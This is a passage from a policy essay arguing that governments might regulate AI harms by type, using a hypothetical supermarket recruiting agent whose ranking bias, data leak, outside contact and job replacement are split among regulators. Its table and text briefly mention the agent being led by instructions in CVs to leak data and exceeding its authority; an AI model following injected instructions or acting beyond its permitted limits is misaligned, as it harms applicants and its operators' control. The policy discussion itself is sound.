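The comparison shows how the word "safety" could narrow a debate, but not that it has done so for AI. Chen himself notes that President Biden's 2023 order on AI covered housing, work and education under the title of safety. Auditing an agent doesn't prevent a union from bargaining over it or a parliament from banning it. Some safety methods allow more than he suggests, since Khlaaf's method can end with a decision not to use the system.

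But a broader definition doesn't fully answer Chen's argument and could strengthen it. If a government puts job losses under AI safety, it may assign the problem to people whose main skill is testing models. The recruiters need notice, severance pay or a say in whether the chain buys the agent, and testing can't provide any of these. A government can therefore count job losses among the harms of AI without making its AI safety institute responsible for them.

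### Regulating by type of harm

Governments could instead stop looking for one definition and regulate each type of harm separately, as many existing laws already do. The next table shows one way they might divide the supermarket case. Alignment here means the agent does what the chain wants within the limits the chain has set.

| Effect | Who could deal with it | What they could require | What alignment could contribute |
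|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking | An equality regulator | Comparisons of equally qualified applicants, and a way to appeal | Retraining, once someone has defined a fair ranking |
| Leak | A data protection authority | Limits on which files the agent can open, and prompt notice to applicants | Training the agent to ignore instructions in CVs |
| Contact | A regulator for AI agents | A person's approval for messages to outsiders, and tests of whether the agent respects its limits | A large part of the solution |
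| Replacement | A labour ministry | Notice, consultation and help with retraining | Nothing, and it may speed up the dismissals |

Under this arrangement, the equality regulator can begin work without waiting for researchers to agree on what alignment is, and it probably has more experience in dealing with discrimination than an AI safety institute. Officials also have to state which harm each measure should reduce. Alignment researchers can then receive money for the problems they help to solve, without having to present their work as the answer to all of them.

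The main weakness is that one agent causes all four effects, so fixing one can worsen another. Lin and colleagues warn that training a system to resist attacks may make it less accurate or fair in ordinary use. To prevent another leak, the chain might set its agent to reject any CV with an unusual layout or history. That would satisfy the data protection authority, but people who had changed careers or worked abroad might no longer get interviews, so somebody has to examine the whole system after each change. François and colleagues recommend keeping a record of a system's components and data throughout development, which would at least give every regulator the same facts.

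New harms may also have no regulator. Most countries have a body that handles discrimination, but it is less clear who handles an AI agent that exceeds its authority without causing a data breach or breaking a contract. If each regulator acts only on the harms on its own list, the first few cases may go uninvestigated.

The division also assumes that a country has enough regulators. Segun and colleagues report that only 26.8% of the African states in their data showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and they found no dedicated AI safety institute on the continent. They propose prioritising the rights of people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms, setting up an African AI safety institute, improving public understanding of AI, creating an early warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages, and holding a yearly forum under the African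 Union. A country with a handful of qualified staff may do better to join a shared institute with a broad remit than to divide those staff among four offices.

Even a country with strong regulators would benefit from a small office that uses a broad definition. François and colleagues' definition would suit it, if the government made clear that harm counts whether or not anyone intended it. The office would collect reports, look for harms that no regulator covers and check whether fixing one problem had caused another. Specific laws would still set out what companies must do. The office would need the power to demand written answers from other departments, because otherwise the labour ministry could ignore its report on the supermarket's recruiters.
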